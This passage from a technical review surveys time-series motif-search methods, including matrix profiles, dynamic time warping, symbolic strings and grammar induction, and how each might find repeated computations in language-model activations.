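They explain the picture with the string d3icdmy19qicdmnu19a, in which "icdm" and "19" each occur twice. A four-letter repeat contains four matching windows of one letter, three of two letters, two of three and one of four. Each occurrence therefore appears as a triangle that narrows upwards, and its tip gives the position and full length of the repeat. With real-valued data, the triangle's edges are softer, but the tip still suggests a length.

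Madrid and colleagues' algorithm, SKIMP, starts with the middle length, then takes the middle of each half, and so on. It estimates the rows for the remaining lengths from those it has computed, so a coarse picture of the whole range appears early. They say that 1% of the full running time almost always gives a result nearly indistinguishable from the full one, but on a series resembling a year of readings from a distillation column, SKIMP took just under 3% of the work to bring the error below 10%. They give the time as under 41 minutes, compared with ten hours for the full computation, but 41 minutes is 7% of ten hours, not 3%.

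DNA provides a better check, because biologists already know where some of the repeats are. In a termite's mitochondrial DNA, converted to a series of 16,326 numbers, the method found repeats of about 66 and 612 bases, compared with published lengths of 66 and 600. In soybean DNA, with 402,540 bases, it placed two repeats within 26 bases of their published positions and overestimated their lengths by 2% and 5%. Searching all 9,001 lengths in the soybean DNA would take about 42 days, although the basic shape of the heat map emerged in half a day. The shortest of these repeats has 66 steps and the others have hundreds or thousands, so they are much easier to find than a ten-token motif.

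STUMPY includes functions that compute the pan matrix profile on ordinary processors, clusters and GPUs.

### Every length in one pass

*Panache*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, reads the series once and looks for motifs at all lengths along the way. It describes each window by its Fourier coefficients, which record how strongly the window varies at each frequency. Subtracting a window's mean changes only the coefficient for frequency zero, and dividing by the standard deviation scales the others equally. When the window moves one step, each coefficient X_k follows from its old value:

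new X_k = e^(2πik/m) · (X_k − value leaving + value entering).

The algorithm keeps the first few coefficients for every second length and uses them for locality-sensitive hashing. It compares each new window with at most 128 earlier candidates. The stored coefficients also give a lower bound on the distance, which rules out most candidates before the exact calculation. In one heart recording, this bound ruled out 214 of 215 candidates. At the end, the algorithm searches overfull hash groups more thoroughly and checks the skipped lengths around the best pairs.

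Skipping lengths is safe only if motifs persist from one length to the next. In the preprint's test, a motif stayed a best match for a median of eight consecutive lengths.

The largest test covered five million values and all 51 window lengths from 30 to 80. The search took 6 minutes on a 44-core server and needed 35.5 gigabytes of memory. SCAMP took 7.95 hours on the same server and 38 minutes on a GPU.

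*Panache* reports that the search recovered all of the top 20 motifs in every test, but it counts a motif as recovered if the search finds any pair of the same length at nearly the same distance. In the largest test, none of the 20 was at the right position. The data for that test was a shorter series repeated many times, which creates exact copies and makes close pairs easy to find. On a heartbeat dataset of 630,000 values, 8 of the 20 were at the right position. Position matters for activations because a different pair at the same distance could come from a different computation.

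The next table compares the three algorithms. Here n is the length of the series and p is the number of neighbours that VALMOD stores per window.

| Algorithm | What it finds | Exact? | How the time grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALMOD | The motif pair at each length | Yes | n² log p for the first length, then between np and (n² log n)/p for each further one |
| SKIMP | Every window's nearest neighbour at each length | Yes, if it runs to the end | n² for each length |
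| *Panache* | Close pairs at each length | Its distances are exact, but it can miss closer pairs | Almost in proportion to n |

### Searching every length in activations

For plain Euclidean and cosine distance, activations don't need any of these algorithms. The matrix-multiplication shortcut described earlier computes E(i, j), the squared distance between tokens i and j, once for all window lengths. Lengthening two windows by one token then adds a single entry:

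D²_(m+1)(i, j) = D²_m(i, j) + E(i+m, j+m).

The program can add up the entries one at a time and record the best neighbour at each length. Each length takes about two seconds, so the 29 lengths from 4 to 32 would add about a minute to the minute that the multiplication takes. The result is an exact pan matrix profile for a million tokens, and it needs only about 0.2 gigabytes of storage. At the same rate, a billion tokens on 40 GPUs would take about 19 days for the multiplication and another 17 for the 29 lengths, so a coarser set of lengths makes more sense. The exclusion zone must also grow with the window, because a zone that prevents overlap between 4-token windows is too narrow for 32-token windows.

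Z-normalised distances are much more expensive:

- **SKIMP** would work if each row became a search over all 4,096 dimensions. At 2.3 hours per length on one V100, 29 lengths would take almost three days.
- **VALMOD** loses the property that makes it fast. One can still add up the lower bounds of all the dimensions, but each dimension has its own ratio σ_m / σ_(m+k). The order of the neighbours can then change with length, so storing only the first five is no longer safe.
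- *Panache* would have to keep Fourier coefficients for every dimension. For an eight-token window it keeps three, each made of two numbers, so it stores six numbers in place of eight. For a million tokens, that takes 98 gigabytes per length. Reducing the activations to 50 dimensions first would cut this to 1.2 gigabytes.

### Settling on a length

After searching a range of lengths, one can plot the position of the closest pair against window length and look for consecutive lengths over which it stays the same. In Linardi and colleagues' astronomical data, the top motif stayed in about the same place at every length, while in the muscle recording it moved several times. This criterion assumes that real repeats persist over more lengths than accidental ones. Copied text is a problem because a 40-token quotation matches its copy at every length up to 40. After removing copies, one can choose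 the length at which the pair is closer than the closest unrelated pair by the most standard deviations.

Description length, used earlier to choose dimensions, can also choose a window length. The method stores one window in full, predicts the other from it, and counts the bits saved. A longer window saves more bits as long as the added tokens match. In the 12-token example, the two steps are 30% closer than average, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3 between them and saves about 7 bits per token. Beyond the end of the repeat, the prediction is wrong and adds about 7.5 bits per token, so the saving peaks at 12 tokens. Identifying the pair among two million takes about 21 bits, which cancels most of the 27 bits that a four-token window saves.

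These numbers assume normally distributed values and 100 independent coordinates per token, and they also depend on the prediction method. Storing the plain difference between the two windows, as in the earlier example with four-bit numbers, would save nothing here because the differences vary more than the original values. Grammar-based methods, which first turn the series into symbols, use a similar idea to find repeats of different lengths.

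The text can also suggest a length. If a model's reasoning steps mostly take 15 to 40 tokens, a search for whole steps could cover that range. This assumes that the computation starts and ends with the written step. But carrying a digit may take two or three tokens within a step, and a strategy such as trying a case and rejecting it may span several steps. The lengths of sentences and steps are therefore more useful for setting the limits of the search than for choosing a single length.

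## Repeats that run at different speeds

A model can go through the same steps in 11 tokens in one place and 17 in another, and a search that compares windows token by token will usually miss the repeat. Dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance measure that can stretch or compress time, solves this problem for recordings in which a slower version stays longer at each value. Activations tend to jump at every token, so DTW probably works less well on them. Matching only the beginning and end of a repeat looks more promising. Nobody seems to have used either method to find motifs in activations.

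### When the same steps take more tokens

Suppose one answer contains "7 + 5 = 12, carry 1 to the tens" and another contains "8 plus 6 makes 14, so we write down 4 and carry 1 to the tens". If every word, number and symbol is one token, the first takes 11 tokens and the second 17. The first six tokens line up. After that, a lock-step comparison pairs "carry 1 to the tens" with "so we write down 4" and misses the rest of the repeat.

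Tokenizers cause a smaller version of the same problem. A common word may be one token while a rarer word in the same role is three. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the activations at the first two tokens of the rarer word can't reflect the whole word. Keeping only the last token of each word avoids most of this mismatch by giving the series one time step per word, but it doesn't help when one explanation uses more words than another.

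### Dynamic time warping

Suppose the series 0 1 3 0 repeats more slowly as 0 1 1 3 3 0. Comparing the first four steps of each one by one gives differences of 0, 0, 2 and −3, so the Euclidean distance is √13. DTW can match one step to several, so it matches the single 1 to both 1s and the single 3 to both 3s, which gives a distance of zero.

To find the best matching, let c(i, j) be the squared distance between step i of one window and step j of the other. A program fills in a table of running totals:

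γ(i, j) = c(i, j) + min( γ(i−1, j−1), γ(i−1, j), γ(i, j−1) ).

It starts with γ(1, 1) = c(1, 1) and treats entries outside the table as infinite. The DTW distance is the square root of the last entry. For the two example series, the table looks like this, with the best path in bold:

| | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | **0** | 1 | 2 | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| **1** | 1 | **0** | **0** | 4 | 8 | 9 |
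| **3** | 10 | 4 | 4 | **0** | **0** | 9 |
| **0** | 10 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | **0** |

The recurrence requires the path to start at the first step of both series, end at the last step of both, never move backward in time, and never skip a step in either series.

An optional fourth constraint, a band limit, allows step i to match step j only if |i − j| ≤ w. The example needs w = 2, because the 3 in third place matches the 3 in fifth place. With w = 0 and windows of equal length, only the diagonal remains and DTW becomes Euclidean distance. *Searching and mining trillions of time series subsequences under Dynamic Time Warping* (2016), a blog post about work by Rakthanamanon and colleagues, also describes Euclidean distance as a special case of DTW.

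For two windows of m steps, the full table has m² entries, and a band reduces this to m(2w + 1) − w(w + 1). With m = 8 and w = 2, that is 34 entries instead of 64. The program has to fill in a new DTW table for every pair of windows. It can't update the previous table as it did with the sliding sums earlier, because the best path may change completely when both windows move one step.

### One alignment or thousands

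Sequences of 4,096-dimensional activations can be warped in two ways. A shared alignment uses one path for all dimensions, with c(i, j) as the squared distance between two complete vectors. The other method finds a separate path for each dimension and adds up the resulting distances.

Separate paths can erase the order of events. Suppose two features fire one after the other in window A and in the opposite order in window B:

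| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Window A | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 |
| Window B | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 |

Each feature matches perfectly when aligned separately, so the total distance is zero. A shared alignment can match only one of the two events, which gives a squared distance of 2.

A single alignment shared by all dimensions suits activations. The model computes every dimension of an activation at the same token, so extra words delay them all equally. A shared alignment also depends only on distances between whole vectors, so rotating the residual stream doesn't change it. Separate alignments for each dimension would work better for sensors that respond with different delays.

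The shared version is also much faster. Each c(i, j) is an entry of E, the matrix of squared distances between tokens, which one matrix multiplication produces. If a table entry takes as long to compute as one SCAMP update, computing one entry for every pair of windows in a million tokens would take about two seconds. With eight-token windows and w = 2, the full computation would then take a little over a minute on one V100, about as long as the multiplication, while separate paths would take more than three days.

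### Exact search with bounds

For a one-dimensional series with long windows, filling in a table for every pair is much too slow. In *Matrix Profile XXII* (2020), Alaee, Mercer and colleagues introduced SWAMP, an algorithm that avoids most of this work. It uses upper and lower bounds on the DTW matrix profile that are quick to compute, so it rarely has to compute the exact values.

Lock-step distance is an upper bound on the DTW distance, because lock-step alignment is one of the paths DTW minimizes over. As in VALMOD, the program can skip every window whose lower bound exceeds the smallest upper bound found so far and run DTW only on the rest.

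Warping can change which motif ranks first. In a recording that contains dishwasher cycles, Alaee and colleagues compared a pair of cycles with an uninteresting pair. Under Euclidean distance, the uninteresting pair was closer, at 4.08 against 9.79 for the cycles. DTW lowered the uninteresting pair's distance only slightly, to 3.84, but lowered the cycles' distance to 2.78. This example shows that warping can recover a real repeat, but the result depends on the cycles being smooth curves that run a little faster or slower.

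Good bounds save a lot of time. Rakthanamanon and colleagues used four such optimisations to cut a gesture-recognition test from 128.6 minutes to under 3 seconds. That test compared recordings with known gestures, which is easier than comparing every window with every other.

A common lower bound would be weak for activations. It compares each step of one window with the range of values the other window takes within the band, and counts only how far the step falls outside that range. The range is narrow for a smooth curve but wide if the values jump independently at every token. In that case, with w = 2, the bound averages only about 11% of the lock-step squared distance.

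The matrix E gives a better lower bound. Every token of the first window must match at least one token within the band, so the sum of each token's smallest entry within the band can never exceed the squared DTW distance. If each token has 100 effective coordinates, as in earlier examples, this bound averages roughly 85% of the lock-step squared distance for unrelated windows. The full calculation is so fast for 8-token windows that no bound is needed, but a bound would save time for windows of 32 tokens or more.

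SWAMP still compares windows of equal length. If the fast version in the earlier example continues with two 5s, its six-step window is 0 1 3 0 5 5, and DTW must match the 5s to something in 0 1 1 3 3 0. Warping reduces the squared distance only from 42 to 38. Fixed windows work when parts of a repeat speed up and slow down while its total length stays about the same, but not when one version takes 11 tokens and the other 17.

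### LoCoMotif

LoCoMotif finds repeats of different lengths. It avoids four limitations: finding only pairs, needing a fixed length, being unable to handle variation in speed, and working in only one dimension. According to Van Wesenbeeck, Yurtman and colleagues (2023), every earlier method had at least one of these.

LoCoMotif starts from a self-similarity matrix, which records how alike every two steps of the series are. A repeat at the same speed appears as a diagonal line, as in the recurrence plots described earlier. If the second occurrence is slower, the slope of the line changes, and if its speed varies, the line bends. LoCoMotif searches the matrix for these lines, or paths. For example, a path that covers tokens 100 to 110 on one axis and 400 to 416 on the other links a stretch of 11 tokens with one of 17. All the paths that cross a given stretch lead to further occurrences, which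 together form a candidate motif set. The algorithm scores the candidates and returns the best ones.

The method substantially outperformed existing ones in its developers' tests. The developers also designed the evaluation measure and supplied the benchmark data, so the result needs independent confirmation.

For activations, the self-similarity matrix could be computed from E, so the number of dimensions is not a problem, but the size of the matrix is. The matrix for a 16,384-token answer takes up about 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and the full matrix for a million tokens is too large to store. Splitting the matrix into tiles is awkward because a path can run from one tile into the next. LoCoMotif is therefore best suited to searching single documents.

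*Steering the LoCoMotif* (Yurtman, Van Wesenbeeck et al., 2025) added constraints to LoCoMotif, which often returned real but unwanted repeats. In one recording, a patient performs an arm exercise in three ways, ten times each. LoCoMotif mostly found fragments of the exercise and idle periods. The constrained version found exactly the three wanted sets. Its constraints were that each type occurs about ten times, every repetition starts and ends at rest, and each type has its own range of durations.

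Constraints can be hard or soft. A hard constraint rules out a motif set, whereas a soft one gives it a desirability D between 0 and 1. The algorithm tries to choose the sets M_1, M_2 and so on that maximise

Σ_i D_i(M_i) · φ(M_i),

where φ measures how good a set is without any outside knowledge. If the user asks for five to seven occurrences, for example, a set with only two gets a desirability of 2/5. There are far too many possible combinations to try them all, so the algorithm picks one set at a time and may miss the best combination.

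Several constraints in the catalogue would be useful for activations. A length range of 4 to 32 tokens would exclude extreme warping, and a mask could allow motifs to start only at the beginning of a sentence. Another constraint controls overlap between occurrences. As with the annotation vectors, the user should set these from the tokens alone, before seeing any motifs.

In tests on physiotherapy data, a motif benchmark and recordings from other fields, the constrained version did better than methods that can use only limited forms of outside knowledge. Part of that advantage comes from the extra information it received. The tests don't show how well it works when nobody knows how often a pattern occurs or how long it should be, as is the case with activations.

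### Matching only the beginning and the end

DTW has to match every step in one sequence to a step in the other. In the example of the two sums, the longer version inserts six extra tokens, "so we write down 4 and", rather than spending longer on the steps the two versions share. DTW must still match each extra token to a token in the shorter version.

Imani and Keogh, in *Matrix Profile XIX*, describe a similar problem with recordings of insects feeding. The behaviour has a regular beginning and end, but the middle may contain four peaks or six, and DTW cannot map four peaks to six. They propose semantic motifs, in which two stretches match if they begin alike and end alike. Each consists of a prefix and a suffix of s steps, separated by a gap of up to r steps that the search ignores. The distance is

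D(prefix a, prefix b) + D(suffix a, suffix b).

One of their examples is a phone recording of lift rides. Every ride up starts with a bump and ends with a dip, and the length of the flat part between them depends on the number of floors. The search matched two rides lasting 26 and 20 seconds.

Trying every combination of gaps for every pair of prefixes would take time proportional to n²r²s. Imani and Keogh reduce this to n². They compute the distances between all windows of length s, then find the smallest distance in the block of permitted suffixes for each pair of prefixes. They use a running minimum to avoid searching the whole block again each time the windows move.

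The method should transfer easily to activations. The matrix-multiplication shortcut already computes the distances between short windows, and the running minimum should add only a few seconds for a million tokens.

In the two sums, the five-token prefixes would be "7 + 5 = 12" and "8 plus 6 makes 14", and both suffixes would be "carry 1 to the tens". The gaps between prefix and suffix are one and seven tokens long. Suppose that corresponding tokens are 30% closer in squared distance than unrelated ones, that the six extra tokens in the longer gap match nothing, and that each token has 100 independent coordinates. The next table compares the repeat with the closest unrelated pair in a 2,000-token text.

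| Method | The repeat | Closest unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-step, 11 tokens | 16% closer than average | 20% closer |
| DTW, 11 tokens against 17 | 19% closer | At least 16% closer |
| Semantic motif, gaps of up to 7 tokens | 30% closer | Up to 23% closer |

Lock-step comparison misses the repeat, DTW might find it, and the semantic motif stands out clearly. The figures for unrelated pairs under the last two methods are only bounds, because a free choice of path or gap gives these pairs more ways to match by chance. Longer gaps add more ways, and Imani and Keogh suggest keeping r to at most a small multiple of the prefix length.

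The method also requires the repeat to have a recognisable beginning and end. The two endings here use identical words, so this pair would need the same checks for repeated text as any other pair.

### Evidence from neural networks

*Encoding Sensory and Motor Patterns as Time-Invariant Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Goudar and Buonomano, 2017) provides the best evidence that a network can follow similar paths at different speeds. Goudar and Buonomano trained networks to take a spoken digit as input and then write it. In the speed experiment, they trained a 2,100-unit network on each digit at 0.7, 1 and 1.4 times its original duration, then tested it on durations from half to twice the original.

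After training, the paths for fast and slow versions of a digit stayed much closer together than in an untrained network, even at speeds outside the training range. The paths ran in parallel, some distance apart. For slow speech, the network's activity moved more slowly and along a longer path. A motif search on such data would therefore need to handle a constant offset as well as a change in speed. Subtracting each window's mean would remove much of the offset.

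The training method partly explains this result. The researchers took the network's path for one recording of a digit, stretched or compressed it to match the durations of other recordings, and trained the network to reproduce these versions. The similarity at speeds not used in training is therefore more informative than the similarity at the three training speeds.

The experiment does not show that transformers behave this way. The recurrent network received continuous sound in one-millisecond steps, and each unit responded over about 25 milliseconds, so its activity had to change smoothly. A transformer's activation can change completely from one word to the next. The slow recordings were also uniformly stretched copies, whereas a wordy explanation uses different words from a short one.

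In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used DTW in an experiment on activations, but not to compare the activations themselves. They studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then inserted them at each step of another. If the robot followed the first task's movements, they counted this as an override.

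The two tasks might be at different phases at the same step, for example with one arm still reaching while the other is already lifting. The researchers therefore used DTW to align the paths of the robot's hand, and inserted the activations according to that alignment. With 54 episodes per condition, the results were:

| How they ordered the recorded activations | Override rate |
|---|---|
| By step number | 100% |
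| Aligned by DTW | 94.4% |
| Shuffled | 87.0% |
| No insertion | 0% |

DTW and step number differed by three episodes, which is well within chance (p = 0.243). Shuffling did significantly worse than step number (p = 0.013), so order matters somewhat. But most of the effect remained after shuffling, and DTW and shuffling differed by only four episodes.

DTW also changed little in this test, leaving the original order intact for five of the nine task pairs. In three other versions of the model, it changed about 70% of the steps. The override rate in those versions was 98% to 100% with alignment by step number, 67% to 69% with DTW and 70% to 72% with shuffling, so DTW was no better than a random order.

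These results support the claim that the inserted activations control the robot's movement, largely regardless of their order. They provide little evidence about motif search, because the two tasks were different, so there was no repeated computation to align, and the experiment measured movement rather than the similarity of two activation sequences. It does show that an alignment can be plausible for behaviour without being useful for activations.

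### How warping creates false repeats

Suppose an SAE feature is active for one token in one window and for seven in another, giving 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 and 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0. The lock-step distance is √6, but the DTW distance is zero because DTW can match the single 1 to all seven. In washing machine data, the two windows would show the same event at different speeds, but in a language model they probably show different things, such as a brief response to one word and a topic that lasts a whole sentence.

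Full activations offer some protection against false matches from DTW. In windows of equal length, every detour from the diagonal makes the path longer and adds at least one more distance to the total. With 100 effective coordinates per token, distances between unrelated tokens vary by only about 14%, so a detour through closer matches rarely lowers the total. With five coordinates, distances vary by 63%, and a detour often does lower it. Reducing the dimension too far before using DTW therefore risks false matches.

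Dividing the total by the length of the path removes this protection. Suppose two eight-token windows, A and B, have unrelated activations. After subtracting the mean, every activation has length L except the last one in A and the first one in B, which are close to zero. Lock-step comparison gives a total of 14L² over eight pairs, or 1.75L² per pair. DTW can also match the first token of B to all of A, and then the last token of A to the rest of B. The total is again 14L², but over 15 pairs, so the average falls to 0.93L² and the windows look almost twice as close, although nothing in them repeats.

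Differences in length can also skew DTW. Grant and colleagues also used DTW, divided by path length, to judge which of two tasks a robot's movement resembled. On long tasks, the movement was closer to the inserted task in only 45.8% of 24 episodes when measured by DTW, but in 95.8% when measured by a step-by-step comparison of directions. They attribute the gap to episodes that ended early and so looked more like the shorter of the two recordings.

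Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, ran into related problems when they used DTW to compare how customers' intentions develop in real and simulated conversations. They added a penalty for differences in length, reduced the score of sequences that hardly change, and divided by the length of the real conversation instead of the path. They applied this to a single intent score per turn, but similar precautions make sense for activations:

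- Use a narrow band, such as w = 2 for eight-token windows. This rules out the path in the last example.
- Charge a fixed penalty for every step off the diagonal. A penalty of zero gives ordinary DTW, and a very large one gives lock-step comparison for windows of equal length.
- Divide by a fixed window length, and limit how many tokens a single token can match to two or three.
- Leave out windows that barely change, and remove the outlier dimensions first. Otherwise one newline with a massive activation can match every similar newline in the other window.
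- Extend the exclusion zone to at least the longest permitted match, because warping makes it easier for a window to match a shifted copy of itself.
- Choose the path using a random half of the dimensions, then measure the distance along it in the other half. A path that only exploits noise should lose most of its advantage. This works best after a random rotation, and it can't detect matches caused by repeated words.
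- Run the same search, with the same band and penalties, on unrelated text. Comparing warped distances with a lock-step baseline would make almost any text appear to contain motifs.

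## Turning activations into symbols and finding repeated strings

A program can turn a text into a string by replacing each activation with a symbol, such as the number of its cluster. Ordinary string methods can then list the repeats in roughly linear time, which for a billion tokens means minutes or hours instead of weeks. But two similar activations can get different symbols, which splits a repeat into shorter pieces. Symbols therefore work best for finding candidates, which the program then checks in the original activations.

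The closest work on neural networks is *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the chunking paper mentioned at the start. Both versions find multi-step patterns only in small recurrent networks.

### What symbols save and what they lose

Comparing a million activations with 2,000 cluster centres takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, 0.4% of what the exact search needs. For a billion tokens, this step would take about four minutes on one V100 at half its peak speed, compared with 19 days on 40 V100s for the exact search. Finding the cluster centres takes extra time but needs only a sample of the tokens. A suffix array then lists all positions in the string in the alphabetical order of the text that follows them, which puts repeated stretches next to each other.

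The errors occur at the boundaries between clusters, where two nearly identical activations can get different symbols. A single mismatch breaks an exact repeat. The next table shows how often a whole repeat survives if each step independently keeps its symbol with a given probability.

| Chance that one step keeps its symbol | 4 steps | 8 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 54% |
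| 90% | 66% | 43% | 28% |
| 70% | 24% | 6% | 1% |

Searching for short exact matches and extending them finds many repeats that a search for full-length matches would miss. If each step has a 70% chance of producing matching symbols, only 6% of eight-step repeats match in full, but 78% contain at least three matching symbols in a row. The program can look up these short matches and compute the full distance between the windows around them. Computing the distance also removes false matches, where two activations share a symbol although they are far apart.

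### SAX

SAX (Symbolic Aggregate approXimation), which Lin, Keogh and colleagues introduced in 2003, is the usual way to turn a one-dimensional recording into a string. It z-normalises a window, cuts it into equal segments, averages each segment and assigns each average a letter. The boundaries between letters are quantiles of the normal distribution, which makes all letters about equally common. With four letters, the boundaries are −0.67, 0 and 0.67.

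For example, the window 1 1 3 5 7 5 1 1 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.24. After z-normalisation, its four two-step segments average −0.89, 0.45, 1.34 and −0.89, so the window becomes the word "acda".

*SYMSeqBench* (Zajzon, Bouhadjar and colleagues, 2026) uses SAX to convert recordings into strings. It then estimates a grammar from how often one symbol follows another, and it can generate new strings and convert them back into signals. Because this grammar predicts each symbol only from the one before it, it doesn't list longer repeated strings.

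SAX suits a single smooth curve much better than 4,096 jumpy ones, for several reasons:

- **Too many letters per token.** If every dimension gets its own letter, the symbol for one token is a string of 4,096 letters. Suppose two activations agree in each dimension with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. All their letters then agree only 1.7% of the time.
- **Too many chance matches.** One can instead treat the dimensions as 4,096 separate strings. With four equally common letters and one letter per token, a 2,000-token text would contain about 30 pairs of identical eight-letter strings per dimension by chance, or about 120,000 in total.
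- **Averaging.** Neighbouring values on a smooth curve are similar, so averaging them loses little. If activations jump at every token, the average removes most of what a motif search needs.
- **Massive activations.** If one value in an eight-token window is enormous, z-normalisation moves the other seven to about −0.38. Without averaging, all seven become "b", whatever their original order.

Boundary errors are common even with very few letters. Suppose two normally distributed values have a correlation of 0.9 and the alphabet has two letters, one for values above the median and one for values below. The two values get the same letter 86% of the time, so eight independent pairs all match only 29% of the time.

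### One symbol for the whole activation

Clustering whole activations, known as vector quantisation, avoids the first two problems because it produces one symbol per token. The standard method, k-means, places k centres so that activations lie as close as possible to their nearest centre, then uses the number of that centre as each activation's symbol. The cluster numbers in the LessWrong post described earlier would only need to be listed in text order to form a string.

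As when computing distances, outlier dimensions should be removed and the corpus average subtracted before clustering. Otherwise, several clusters may mostly separate newlines from other tokens. The clustering should also use single activations, because of the problem with overlapping windows described earlier.

Another option is to use the index of each token's strongest SAE feature as its symbol. Researchers can often interpret such a feature, so the string may be readable. But if 20 features are active at a token, the symbol ignores 19. If the two strongest features have strengths of 3.0 and 2.9, a small change in context can swap their order and change the symbol. A feature for the document's language or topic could also stay strongest for hundreds of tokens, giving a long run of one symbol. Choosing the feature that is furthest above its own average in the document would reduce this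 last problem.

### Finding rules in a string

Grammar induction compresses a string by replacing repeated parts with rules. Sequitur, which Nevill-Manning and Witten published in 1997, reads the string from left to right, ensuring that no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice in the grammar without overlapping and that every rule is used at least twice.

In the 12-symbol string a b c d a b e a b c d f, each letter stands for a cluster of activations.

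| Newly read | String so far | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| a b c d | a b c d | None |
| a b | A c d A | A → a b |
| e a b | A c d A e A | A → a b |
| c | B d A e B | A → a b; B → A c |
| d | C A e C | A → a b; C → A c d |
| f | C A e C f | A → a b; C → A c d |

When Sequitur reads the second d, the pair B d occurs twice, so it creates the rule C → B d. Rule B is then used only once, inside C, so Sequitur copies B's contents into C and deletes B. The final grammar, built without a preset window length, contains a four-step motif, "abcd", at positions 1 and 8. It also contains a two-step motif, "ab", at position 5 and inside both copies of "abcd".

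Re-Pair, which Larsson and Moffat published in 1999, reads the whole string before replacing anything. It replaces the most frequent pair with a new symbol and repeats this until no pair occurs twice. Here it replaces "ab", then "A c", then "B d". The result is the same five-symbol string as Sequitur's, but Re-Pair keeps the extra rule B → A c. Many tokenizers build their vocabularies in nearly the same way, by merging frequent pairs of neighbouring symbols.

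Both algorithms run in roughly linear time, but they are sensitive to boundary errors. If the second c in the example falls just across a boundary and becomes g, they find only the rule A → a b and miss the four-step motif. Both are also greedy, so an early replacement can prevent a better one.

**GrammarViz** applies this idea to recordings. It slides a window along the series, turns each position into a SAX word, and runs grammar induction on the words. Each rule then corresponds to stretches of the original recording. If several windows in a row produce the same word, GrammarViz keeps only the first, so a slow and a fast version of a pattern can yield the same string. This relies on neighbouring windows being similar, as they usually are in a smooth recording. Neighbouring windows of activations often differ, so GrammarViz would drop fewer duplicates and be less able to match patterns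 that vary in speed.

**CHIME**, by Gao and Lin (2019), uses an approximate search to find motifs of different lengths that involve only some dimensions of a recording. The user sets a minimum length. This is the right kind of motif for activations, but with thousands of dimensions CHIME would also find the chance matches described above.

### Automata, LSTMVis and RetoMaton

Researchers turned hidden states into symbols long before they studied transformers, usually to extract an automaton. An automaton is a set of states joined by arrows that show which input leads from one state to the next. *Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval* (Alon, Xu and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to papers from 1992 and 1996, mainly on simple artificial languages. Weiss and colleagues extended it to larger recurrent networks in 2018.

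In *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences*, Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2019) trained a small LSTM (long short-term memory network, a type of recurrent network) on 200,000 strings from an artificial grammar. Its hidden layer produced a vector of eight numbers at each step. They clustered these vectors with k-means, made each cluster a state, and drew an arrow whenever one cluster followed another. Finally, they merged equivalent states.

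The automaton accepted 70% to 100% of valid strings from the simpler of two grammars when there were more than 50 clusters, and 85% to 100% when there were more than 100. The test used only valid strings, so an automaton that accepts every string would also pass. Unlike a list of motifs, an automaton can allow sequences that never occurred in the recording, because it can join the start of one path to the end of another.

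LSTMVis, a visual tool for exploring recurrent networks, comes closer to motif search. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, reduce each hidden unit to two symbols, on or off, depending on whether its value reaches a threshold. The user selects a phrase, and the program notes the set S₁ of units that stay on throughout it. For any other stretch of text, S₂ is the set of units that stay on throughout that stretch. The program ranks stretches by the number of units the two sets share,

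|S₁ ∩ S₂|,

and breaks ties by preferring those with fewer additional units. The matches can be longer or shorter than the selected phrase, because a unit only has to stay on from beginning to end. The same rule means that LSTMVis ignores any sequence of changes within the phrase.

Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a two-layer language model with 650 hidden units. When they selected "a very marked improvement", every match was another noun phrase, though the matches began with different words. Selecting a phrase that started with "has invited" returned verb phrases. In a separate analysis of all multi-word phrases in the annotated data, the on/off sets largely separated noun phrases from verb phrases. This is evidence that matching states can reflect more than matching words. However, a person had to supply the phrase, so LSTMVis finds matches for a query and doesn't discover motifs by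 itself.

Alon and colleagues built a much larger automaton, called RetoMaton, from a transformer's activations. They started with a language model that improves its predictions by searching a store of 103 million activations from Wikipedia text, each paired with the token that came next. They grouped the activations into a million clusters and linked each activation to its successor in the text. After one search, the model can follow these links for several tokens instead of searching again. This avoided 81% of the searches without making the predictions worse.

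RetoMaton shows that strings of clustered activations are practical at the scale of 100 million tokens. It provides less evidence about recurring computations, because the automaton follows a link only if the stored token matches the one the model has just produced, so the captured sequences are strings of tokens. Most three-token sequences are common phrases such as ", and the", and one sequence of more than 200 tokens comes from two nearly identical articles on silent films. But some ten-token sequences never appear in the stored text, so the clusters let the automaton combine pieces of different passages.

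### Neural chunking in small networks

Wu and colleagues test what they call the reflection hypothesis, that the activity of a trained network mirrors regularities in its training data. They use three methods, and only the first searches for repeated strings.

This method, discrete sequence chunking, clusters the values of each hidden unit separately. In one experiment, a recurrent network with 12 units learned to predict the next letter in strings where "ABCD" appeared between runs of E. With five clusters per unit, each state becomes a string of 12 digits, one per unit. In Wu and colleagues' example, A corresponds to 221103343111 and B to 213211131132. C and D also have one state each, while E has 12, presumably because the network distinguishes different positions within a run of Es. Looking up the state identified the current letter perfectly in test data.

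The algorithm then merges states that often occur next to each other into chunks, much as Re-Pair does, reads the sequence again using the new chunks, and repeats. The resulting chunks are multi-step motifs. When the training strings had more levels of structure, with words built from shorter words, the algorithm found more chunks and longer ones.

In another test, the vocabulary was CDAB, AB and ABCD, so the same letters could require different predictions. Trained networks went through more distinct states than untrained ones, and the algorithm found more recurring chunks in them. It also found more chunks than there were words. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network may represent one word in several ways, but the extra chunks could also come from using too many clusters.

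To check whether the states affect the output, they also used grafting, which replaces the network's current state with one recorded elsewhere. When they gave the network the state for another letter, together with a suitable input, its prediction changed as expected. In a harder test, a network that had learned ABCD and JKLMN had to learn the combination ABCDLMN. Whenever it reached D, the researchers inserted the state that normally leads to L. This network predicted the new sequence better than an unmodified one. Changing only the input didn't help.

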